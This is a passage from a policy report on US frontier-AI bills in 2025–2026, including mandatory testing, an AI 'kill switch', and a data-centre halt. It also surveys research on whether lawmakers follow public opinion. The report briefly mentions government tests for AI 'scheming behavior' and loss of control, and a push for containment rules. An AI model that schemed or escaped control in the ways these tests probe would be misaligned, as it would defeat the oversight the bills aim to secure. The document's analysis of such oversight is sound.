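The bill would also bar states from setting up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before they train or release a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A flat state ban on training models above a certain size does not clearly fall under any of the three forbidden subjects. A developer would challenge such a ban in court, though, and a judge might read the clause more broadly than its wording.

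ARI also objects that the clause has no end date. Congress could amend it, but a company that liked the federal rules would need to block only one bill to keep them.

### Trahan's changes of November 2026

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to the Targeted News Service. The main changes would make federal rules a minimum standard, let the government issue corrective orders, and create an Office of AI Security to carry out the work.

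A federal floor would reverse the July bill's approach to the states. They would have to accept the federal minimum but could demand more of developers, so California could keep a stricter audit than Washington's. Corrective orders would address the clearest gap in the July text by giving officials an option between a verifier's advice and the suspension of a model. If officials could use such an order to keep a model off the market until its developer fixed it, the power would be at step 3, even if no catastrophe were imminent.

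The update may lose Republican support. The July announcement presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and a federal floor would leave that patchwork in place. In July, Democrats got duties for developers and Republicans got a single set of rules. The update would keep the duties but give up much of the uniformity.

### Other bills on testing and shutdown

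Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing in September 2025, almost a year before the FRONTIER Act. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to start standardised tests, some of them classified, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would check for dangers including loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

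Developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying such a model, or be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not make release depend on a good test result, so it belongs at step 2. It goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because government staff would run the tests. The department would also have to propose longer-term options to Congress, including nationalisation of the most advanced systems.

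The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and harsher. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

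That last duty matters because an order to stop a model accomplishes little if its developer cannot carry it out. The two emergency powers would conflict if Congress passed both bills as written, because the FRONTIER Act would void any other federal action taken against a model over imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing that action expressly referred to Section 8.

Two other efforts are at an earlier stage. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, have released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which they must turn into a bill before any committee can vote on it. In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has worked on AI legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their 2023 bill would have required transparency reports for some AI systems and self-certification for the riskiest. The Commerce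 Committee approved it in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Thune's involvement matters more than most sponsors' because the majority leader decides which bills the Senate debates.

### Proposals to stop building

The proposal nearest the top of the scale is a national halt to data-centre construction. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for one in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers and its harms to workers, communities and the environment. Both sponsors are on the left of American politics, and Republicans controlled both chambers, so the bill had little chance of becoming law in that Congress.

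A halt to data centre construction would slow the growth of computing power but would not directly limit how capable models could become. Companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centres, using better methods and newer chips. The halt would, however, apply to the whole industry at once, unlike an emergency order against one model.

Hawley's testing bill contains no comparable halt. None of the other bills described above would impose a general ban on companies training models more powerful than today's, like the one in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

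### How far the proposals got

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Few advanced, and that month the trade publication Broadband Breakfast counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee and none that had reached the House floor.

Committees most easily approved bills that require little of developers. In June, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) to the full House. The committee's summary lists identifying risks, improving coordination between government and industry, and supporting trustworthy technology, but mentions no penalties for companies. Bills against particular uses of AI have advanced further. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate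 passed a bill in January 2026 to let victims of sexually explicit AI fakes sue the people who make them. In 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent.

The FRONTIER Act did not get that far in the summer or early autumn. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of its Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September and to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A week later, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in pressing House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).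 By 19 November, Trahan was rewriting the bill.

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it has to start from the beginning, even if a committee had already approved it.

Enacted federal law was still at step 0 for frontier models, while large majorities of the public favoured mandatory testing or safety standards, at step 2 or 3. The leading bills were at step 2, with an emergency power at step 3, so they were close to what most people told pollsters they wanted, but Congress had failed to pass them. The president and the Speaker would accept only a narrower range of policies, since Trump's June order ruled out licensing and Johnson had rejected a moratorium.

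The table gives the highest step that each proposal would reach for frontier developers.

| Proposal | Date | Highest step | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | May 2025 | 0, and lower limits in the states | Passed the House; removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | 2 | Introduced, not enacted |
| Executive order against state laws | December 2025 | 0, and pressure on the states | Signed |
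| White House legislative framework | March 2026 | 0, and lower limits in the states | Request to Congress |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | March 2026 | About 1, plus a duty of care | Discussion draft |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data-centre halt | March 2026 | Near 4, but for construction only | Proposed, not enacted |
| Executive order on voluntary testing | June 2026 | 0 | Signed |
| Export-licence letter to Anthropic | June 2026 | 3, for exports only | Issued under existing powers |
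| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | 2 | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | June 2026 | 0 | Approved by committee, 29–0; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | 2, and 3 in an emergency | Introduced; Trahan announced a revision in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | 3, in an emergency | Introduced, not enacted |

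## What lawmakers believe about AI and about their voters

A lawmaker who opposes a popular rule on AI may know that most voters want it and think they are wrong, or may not realise how many want it. Polls of each district could help inform a lawmaker who underestimates support, but would do little to sway one who already knows about it. The main evidence of what lawmakers think about AI is their public statements, while most of the evidence on how well they know their voters comes from research on other issues.

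### The reasons politicians gave in September 2026

Trump denied that there was a serious danger to regulate. On 14 September he announced that he was "breaking another Hoax", the claim that AI would destroy the world (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he saw any effort to limit AI as part of that conspiracy. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) adds that Trump thought a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

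Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would want rules that could cripple their own businesses. A company worried about accidents might want a rule that binds its rivals too, so that it doesn't lose customers by slowing down alone. Or large companies might want rules that small ones can't afford to follow. That motive would justify suspicion of the executives, but it wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary.

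Speaker Johnson was less dismissive. According to Roll Call, he called fears that AI would wipe out humanity overstated and said that companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to. His argument about China doesn't fully support this position, because a slowdown would make America lose ground whether a law or the companies themselves caused it. Johnson may expect few companies to slow down voluntarily, or he may object mainly to the government deciding for them.

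House Speaker Johnson accepts some AI rules. In a March speech published by the office of the Speaker of the House (2026), he promised to "regulate only where we must". In June he wanted a framework that would protect people from AI's harms without stifling innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026).

Roll Call reports that senators of both parties took the risks more seriously than Trump did. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to start with its own "Manhattan Project" on self-regulation, parts of which Congress could later write into law. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, was glad the administration was already doing some informal testing and wanted to "put a little more process around it". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee,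 called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Hawley and Cantwell were asking for something close to step 2 on the scale of restriction, while Tillis would begin at step 0.

Some lawmakers may not have given AI enough thought to have a firm position. The day after Trump's posts, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, according to several who attended. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal close to a vote and pointed to other priorities.

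These statements are better evidence of what lawmakers are willing to defend in public than of why they hold their positions. Still, it would not be unusual for them to put their own judgement ahead of their voters'. Matsusaka (2024) studied 4,094 votes by legislators in nine states on 32 laws that also went to a referendum, so the results showed what each district wanted. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and competitive elections did not reliably bring votes closer to those opinions. Laws put to a referendum are often controversial, so legislators may agree with their districts more often on routine matters.

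### The China argument

Politicians cite the rivalry with China to oppose very different policies. Johnson cited it to oppose a moratorium on AI development. In a March statement supporting the White House's framework for overriding state laws, he and other House Republican leaders said that Congress had to act to "beat China" (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). The policy analyst Adam Thierer told a House committee that European and state rules would undercut American efforts to stay ahead, and asked for a temporary moratorium on excessive regulation.

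The strongest version of the argument against an American limit is roughly as follows. Frontier AI could bring large military and economic advantages, for example by finding flaws in an enemy's software, and an American limit would not bind Chinese developers. Developers also use AI to build better AI, so a country that falls slightly behind might never catch up. If these systems are dangerous, an American limit would not remove the danger, and the most powerful systems would belong to an authoritarian government. A treaty would be risky too, because China might train a forbidden model in secret, while courts, journalists and whistleblowers would make it harder for American companies to do the same.

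One can write the choice as a comparison of expected costs. A restriction is worth adopting if

Δp × C > Δq × D,

where Δp is how much it reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe, C is the cost of that catastrophe, Δq is how much it raises the probability that China takes the lead, and D is the cost of a Chinese lead. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a Chinese lead, a rule that cut its probability by 1 percentage point would be worth up to a 10-point rise in the probability of China leading. Trump and Johnson seem to put Δp near zero, in which case even a small risk of losing the lead is decisive. Δp could even be negative if Chinese developers were more careless than American ones.

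The size of Δq depends on the rule. America could lose its lead if it alone observed a long pause, but an audit done while a company keeps working would hardly slow development. Requiring protection of model weights from theft might make the lead safer. The China argument is therefore much stronger against step 4 than against step 2, where most of the public support lies.

America's lead in computing power also gives it some room to slow down. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the computing power of the leading machines doubled every nine months. If America stopped adding chips and China's total doubled at that rate, China would need about 21 months to close the fivefold gap (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings). America could keep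 adding chips during a pause in training, so its lead could last longer.

But this calculation probably overstates how long America could safely wait. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and China may have kept some of its machines secret. Capability also depends on more than computing power, so a lead in chips does not guarantee an equally long lead in models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on several tests, despite American controls on chip exports. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models.

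An agreement with China would avoid the problem of stopping alone, provided that each side could check on the other. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments track who buys specialised AI chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large training run.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
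3. The developer keeps records of how it trained its models.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match those records.

Verification could work because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than software. It would work less well if China already had a large stock of untracked chips, or if better methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Both governments would also have to let inspectors near some of their most valuable technology. Verification is a reasonable answer to the claim that an agreement is impossible, but there is no tested system yet for a president to rely on.

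Most Americans told Gallup that they wanted both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries, so a lawmaker who cites competition with China as a reason not to restrict AI is not clearly defying voters. The disagreement is over which goal to give up if the country can't have both.

### Misjudging what voters want

Politicians often misjudge opinion in their own districts. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) analysed 3,765 surveys of state politicians from 2012 and 2014. In the main survey, 1,803 candidates for state legislatures, including 685 sitting legislators, estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with various statements. The researchers compared these estimates with how people in the same districts answered a national survey of 56,200 Americans.

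| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always available as a choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
| Police questioning of suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% |

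Politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were on every issue, although their guesses varied with real differences between districts. Republicans made the largest errors, but Democrats erred in the same direction. The pattern held among incumbents and in very competitive districts.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group of people. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to have contacted their House member, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Politicians also appeared to have learned nothing about their voters from the campaign, according to a follow-up survey described by Good Authority, a political science site.

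About a fifth of the candidates responded, a high rate for a survey of politicians, and their districts resembled those of the candidates who did not. The survey is less useful for understanding views on AI because most of the issues it covered had divided the parties for years. A Republican can misjudge a district's views on guns by assuming that it agrees with the party, but in 2026 neither party had a settled position on AI.

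Senior staff have more influence than almost anyone else in Congress over what a member hears. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports an August 2016 survey in which 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar aides estimated their constituents' support for five policies. More than 80 percent said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. Yet 91 percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

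Aides were less accurate about their constituents' views when their own views differed from them, and when they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups. An experiment within the survey suggests that business contact can cause errors. Aides who saw a letter from a business thought it more representative of constituents' views than did aides who saw the same kind of letter from ordinary constituents.

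Another experiment estimated that about 45 percent of aides had changed their mind about a bill after a group donated to their boss. Half of the aides saw a list of experiences, and the other half saw the same list with this experience added. Each aide reported only how many applied, so no one had to admit to any particular one, and the difference between the two averages gave the estimate. It is rough because each half had only about 50 aides.

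The small sample is the survey's main weakness. Only 9.6 percent of the people invited took part, and 54 percent of those who did worked for Democrats, compared with 43 percent of all senior aides. The errors on guns and carbon are probably too common to result from the sample alone, but the survey isn't precise enough to show how common they are in Congress as a whole.

Officials do not always overestimate how conservative the public is. Unelected elites showed less sign of this bias but consistently overestimated how many people agreed with them, according to research discussed in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In paired surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs between 2004 and 2024, foreign policy leaders consistently underestimated public support for American engagement abroad. Lawmakers could therefore underestimate support for an international AI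 agreement even if they favoured one themselves.

If lawmakers underestimate support for regulating AI, the size of their error determines whether they still see a majority for it. In CNN's September poll, 71 percent of adults thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In a district with that level of support, a politician would have to guess more than 21 points too low to mistake the majority for a minority. A smaller error would be enough in a district where support was weaker. The average error was below 21 points on six of the seven issues in the table. A politician who guessed 7 points too low, the average error on same-sex marriage, would still see a majority for more regulation, while one who was off by 36 points, as on background checks, would believe that only 35 percent wanted it.

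### Whether better information changes votes

In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested what happens when legislators learn what their districts think. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending plans for a special legislative session that summer, and sent district results to half of the legislature, chosen at random. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents. Because the selection was random, the difference is good evidence that at least some legislators had misjudged public opinion and cared about getting it right.

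Some legislators may have shown their results to colleagues who had not received any. This would have made the two groups' votes more alike, so the experiment would have understated the effect. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, corrected his earlier claim that the true effect was nearly twice as large, which rested on a coding error. The experiment was too small to detect such sharing.

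In a later study, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard of opinion in their districts. Only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought. One difference is that the New Mexico results concerned a decision legislators were about to make, while the dashboard covered general issues. A poll on a specific AI bill, delivered shortly before a vote, would therefore have a better chance of changing minds than another national survey.

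Telling lawmakers what their voters want might do little to change how they vote on frontier AI. New Mexico's legislators were voting on a fairly obscure budget question, whereas party leaders and the president have taken public positions on frontier AI. A Republican member of Congress who learned that 65 percent of the district wanted mandatory testing would still have to decide whether angering those voters was worse than angering Trump.

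### What officials and experts think about AI

Surveys of local officials suggest that holding office does not turn people against regulation. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers in 2022 and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The results are a useful comparison with Washington, but local officials don't make policy on frontier models, and both surveys came before Trump and other national leaders had taken sides so openly.

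Expertise doesn't seem to reduce support for regulation either. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. The experts were more optimistic: 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Yet 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. The experts do not represent everyone who works on AI, and opinions in both groups may have changed since 2024. Still, people can expect AI to benefit the country and worry that it will be regulated too little, so a lawmaker's optimism alone would not explain opposition to regulation.

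Groups that brief politicians report that lawmakers know little about AI. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, met more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and found that very few were up to date on AI and its risks. Her account is weaker evidence than a survey, because these politicians had agreed to talk to a campaign group and she wanted to persuade them. Members of the US Congress may also have learned a good deal from the events of 2026. But if many still have no firm view, a briefing or a party leader could sway them more easily than the public arguments about China suggest.

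### Whether the difference comes from holding office

Politicians and the public may hold different views partly because they differ in education, age, income and party. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the foreign policy views of 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the public in 12 rounds of surveys from 1975 to 2018. In 2016 the correlation between the two groups' views was 0.38. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.76 in every round. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from the leaders' backgrounds, and ordinary people with those backgrounds would probably differ from the rest of the public in similar ways.

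However, two groups can disagree even when their views are highly correlated. If support for every policy were 20 points lower among leaders than among the public, the correlation would be 1, but the majorities could still differ on many policies. Also, most of Kertzer's leaders were not members of Congress.

Kertzer also compared how leaders and the public reacted in 162 experimental tests, and found a statistically significant difference in only 12 percent. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the overall pattern but questioned how much it proves. Of the 139 tests they considered relevant, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and 30 on leaders. Two groups that both ignore an argument will appear to respond to it the same way. Where the public did respond, the leaders' response differed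 significantly in 43 percent of cases. So we can't assume that an argument that persuades voters to support limits on AI would also persuade lawmakers.

The parties' shares of seats in Congress explain little of the gap on AI. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation. If members of an evenly split chamber thought like their own party's voters, about 70 percent of them would want the same. Members' education and income may lower that figure, since the well-off, highly educated people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment put less weight on safety than others did. But those people also had a stronger preference for government rules over private ones, so members' backgrounds would not lead them to Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves.

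## When policy follows public opinion

Majorities often fail to get what they want from Washington on issues other than AI. Political scientists have measured how often by comparing poll results with government decisions on hundreds of questions. These studies provide a baseline for judging the gap between public opinion and policy on AI, which is unusual only if popular AI rules fail more often than other popular proposals.

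### When opinion changes

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro searched American polls from 1935 to 1979 for questions repeated in the same words, and found 357 cases in which the answers had shifted by more than sampling error could explain. For each case they checked whether policy had moved in the same direction, in the opposite direction or not at all by about a year after the later poll. When policy moved, it went the same way as opinion about two thirds of the time, whereas by chance it would have done so half the time.

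Policy matched public opinion most closely when opinion shifts were large, lasting and on salient issues. The study counted an issue as salient if few people answered "don't know", according to *Page and Shapiro* on Wikisum, an archive of student notes. That measures familiarity with an issue more than concern about it, so daylight saving time would probably count as salient.

Studies of opinion change are of limited use for understanding AI policy, because support for regulating AI has been high and fairly steady. Such stability is normal. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) compared 1,128 repeated questions and found that opinion moved by less than 6 points on 58 percent of them. Only 13 percent of the significant changes were shifts of 20 points or more. For AI, the more useful question is what happens to a proposal that most people already favour.

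### A study of 1,779 proposals

The political scientist Martin Gilens spent years building a data set that can answer this question. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, describe how he and his assistants did it:

1. They collected questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. After removing constitutional amendments, changes that only partly happened and some other cases, they had 1,779.
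2. They estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income.
3. They used news reports and government records to find out whether the change took effect within four years.
4. They recorded which powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed it.

In a simple comparison, policy changes with more public support are more likely to be adopted. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, estimated that a proposed change with 20 percent support had a 19 percent chance of becoming policy, while one with 80 percent support had a 43 percent chance.

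Gilens and Page then tested whose opinion was responsible by including the views of the median earner, the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups in one regression. The coefficient for the median earner fell from 0.64 on its own to 0.03, meaning the median earner's support made almost no difference once the other two predictors were included. The coefficients for the affluent and for interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two predictors held neutral, the chance of a policy change was 18 percent when 20 percent of the affluent supported it and 45 percent when 80 percent did. The chance was 16 percent when five interest groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, and 47 percent when groups strongly favoured it.

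Newspapers reported the result as proof that America was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their findings. Their "affluent" respondents had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so many were managers or two-earner professional couples. Gilens and Page argued that the very rich probably had even more influence, but they could not measure it directly.

### The dispute over whose opinion counts

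The median earner and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their views was 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. To test whether the method works despite this overlap, Bashir (2015) ran a similar regression on simulated data in which the median earner had real influence. When he set the true coefficient at about 0.4, the estimate was close to zero more than 20 percent of the time. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that the median earner has no influence.

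Bashir also found that the two income groups were on opposite sides of only 185 questions, about a tenth of the total, and that the median earner got the preferred outcome on 47 percent of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien analyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win* (2017) and also found that the affluent won only slightly more often.

The near-even split still suggests that the affluent had some extra influence. When the groups disagreed, the median earner was more likely to favor the status quo, which usually prevails in American politics. Despite this advantage, the median earner won only 47 percent of the time.

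Peter Enns also questioned the finding in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), which argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent, because both groups tend to like the same proposals most. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that this kind of representation was not enough. According to Enns's answer, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Gilens named the minimum wage and trade with Japan among the exceptions.

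Enns (2026) adds a statistical objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had found the largest differences in influence between income groups by looking only at questions on which the groups' levels of support diverged. Enns argues that this restriction introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

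| Who likes the proposal more | Support in the middle | Support among the affluent | Share that become policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The middle | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The middle | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among proposals that the affluent like more, those with 20 points more support in the middle have a success rate 10 points higher. The same is true among proposals that the middle likes more. But if we combine all four rows, proposals with 30, 50 and 70 percent support in the middle all succeed 35 percent of the time on average, so the middle seems to have no influence.

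But the table fits the opposite conclusion just as well. Success rises steadily with support among the affluent, from 25 to 45 percent, so a government that listened only to them would produce these figures. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related doubt in an exchange with Enns, published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of …”?* (2026). Enns's own paper finds that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent favour them more than other groups do, and Gelman thought this sounded much like the original claim. Enns answered that this was a different mechanism. In the notation of the responsiveness regression, it raises α, the general chance of success, while the debate had been about β, the reaction to opinion. The distinction matters for theory, but under either mechanism proposals that the affluent dislike are at a disadvantage.

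The conflict between the middle and the affluent probably matters less for AI than for taxes, since the well-off people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also wanted government to set the rules. Organised interests are a more likely obstacle. The overlap that Bashir criticised doesn't undermine the estimate for interest groups in the same way, because the correlation between their positions and the median earner's views was only 0.04.

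### What 80 percent support is worth

Gilens's published figures allow a rough calculation for any level of support. If s is the share of the public that favours a change and p is the chance that it becomes policy within four years, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.85 + 0.41 × ln(s / (1 − s)).

For s = 0.8, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.41 and subtracting 0.85 gives −0.28, which corresponds to a p of 43 percent.

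The constant of −0.85 represents the bias towards the status quo. When half the public favours a change, this bias lowers its chance of success from 50 percent to 30 percent.

| Public support for a change | Chance of becoming policy | Chance without the status-quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 36% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% | 64% |
| 90% | 51% | 71% |

At 80 percent support, the status-quo bias therefore lowers a proposal's chance of adoption by 21 percentage points. How much of the shortfall this explains depends on how often we think an 80 percent majority should win. If it should always win, the shortfall is 57 points and the bias accounts for a little over a third of it. If it should win 80 percent of the time, the shortfall is 37 points and the bias accounts for more than half. The rest comes from the weak link between opinion and policy.

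Very popular proposals went through slightly more often than the formula predicts. Of the 240 changes that at least 80 percent of people favoured, 48 percent went through, as did 60 percent of those with at least 90 percent support. The affluent face the same bias. By Bashir's count, changes with at least 80 percent support among the affluent went through 52 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for changes with that much support among median earners.

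The next table applies the formula to four of the AI proposals that pollsters tested.

| AI proposal | Support | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even at the price of slower development | 86% | 47% |
| Mandatory testing before release, with an objection mentioned | 71% | 38% |
| Immediate pause until proven safe, asked on its own | 64% | 35% |
| Stop powerful AI until evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | 23% |

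The choice of poll question affects the predicted chance of a policy less than it affects measured support. When people can choose a milder option, support for a halt falls by 34 points, but the predicted chance of one falls by only 12. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the last row gives a 23 percent chance of a national halt to AI development by 2030, which is hard to believe when the president, the Speaker and most of the companies oppose one.

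The formula gives the record of an average proposal and leaves out much of what makes an AI rule different:

- The kind of change. The data include questions about selling surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia and sending military aid to El Salvador. These need much less from Congress than a new system of regulation does.
- Organised opposition. If most large AI companies fought a rule and no powerful group supported it, the 16 percent that Gilens and Page estimated for such cases would be a better starting point than 47 percent.
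- The period. The questions end in 2002. Roosevelt Institute's *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* argues that American institutions have become more resistant to change, in which case the old rates are too high.
- Partial success. Gilens and Page removed changes that only partly happened, yet a weak version of a popular AI rule is one of the likelier outcomes.
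- Repeated questions. At least nine of the questions concern NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, so the data contain fewer independent decisions than 1,779.
- Events. A serious accident could change the odds within weeks.

Together, the three predictors explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. By this calculation, a rule with 86 percent support would still be slightly more likely to fail than to pass, so failure would be an ordinary result even before we consider anything specific to AI.

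### Why the status quo usually wins

Alan Monroe (1998), cited by the social change research group Sentience Institute, found the same bias in different data, covering federal decisions from 1980 to 1993. The government kept the status quo 70 percent of the time when the public favoured it, but made changes the public wanted only about 45 percent of the time.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, interviewed people on every side and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about six in ten of the issues. The researchers also compared the sides' campaign contributions, lobbying budgets, memberships and other resources, and found that the better-resourced side was only modestly more likely to win.

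Resources can still matter despite this result. Baumgartner and his colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects earlier struggles, in which well-resourced groups usually did well. Those groups then spend much of their money defending what they have, and when they succeed, policy stays the same. In the data that Gilens and Page used, interest groups mostly opposed change on 55 percent of the issues on which they took sides, and mostly favoured it on 36 percent. Baumgartner and his colleagues also found that when policy did change, it often changed a great deal, because changing it at all took a lot of pressure.

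For frontier models, the federal status quo is step 0 on the scale of restriction, so the bias favours companies that want no new duties. It works against them when they want Congress to override existing state laws, because those laws are also part of the status quo.

### How much salience helps

Lax and Phillips's study of 39 state policies is one of the best sources on salience. National surveys have too few respondents in most states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips estimated how views varied by age, race, sex, education and state. They then used census data to weight these estimates by the number of people of each type in each state. This let them compare opinion and law on the same policy across all 50 states.

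Policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that got more attention. Attention was one of the three largest influences found, along with term limits and how professional a state's legislature was. The strength of interest groups affected whether policy was too liberal or too conservative more than it affected how often policy differed from what the majority wanted.

A follow-up, *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* (2018), examined seven health and immigration policies between 2008 and 2014, when both subjects were getting a lot of attention. The mismatch between opinion and policy shrank somewhat. States were also more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided, even after the study accounted for their previous policy. This is encouraging for supporters of AI rules, who have lopsided majorities. But the study covered only seven policies, and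 health care had been a central issue in national elections for years, while AI had only just become a top-five concern for many voters.

In *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw studied state policy from the 1930s onward. They found that public opinion had a small effect in any one year, but these effects accumulated, so states gradually moved towards what their residents wanted. Supporters of an AI rule could take this as a reason for patience, though gradual change may come too late if the danger they fear arrives within a few years.

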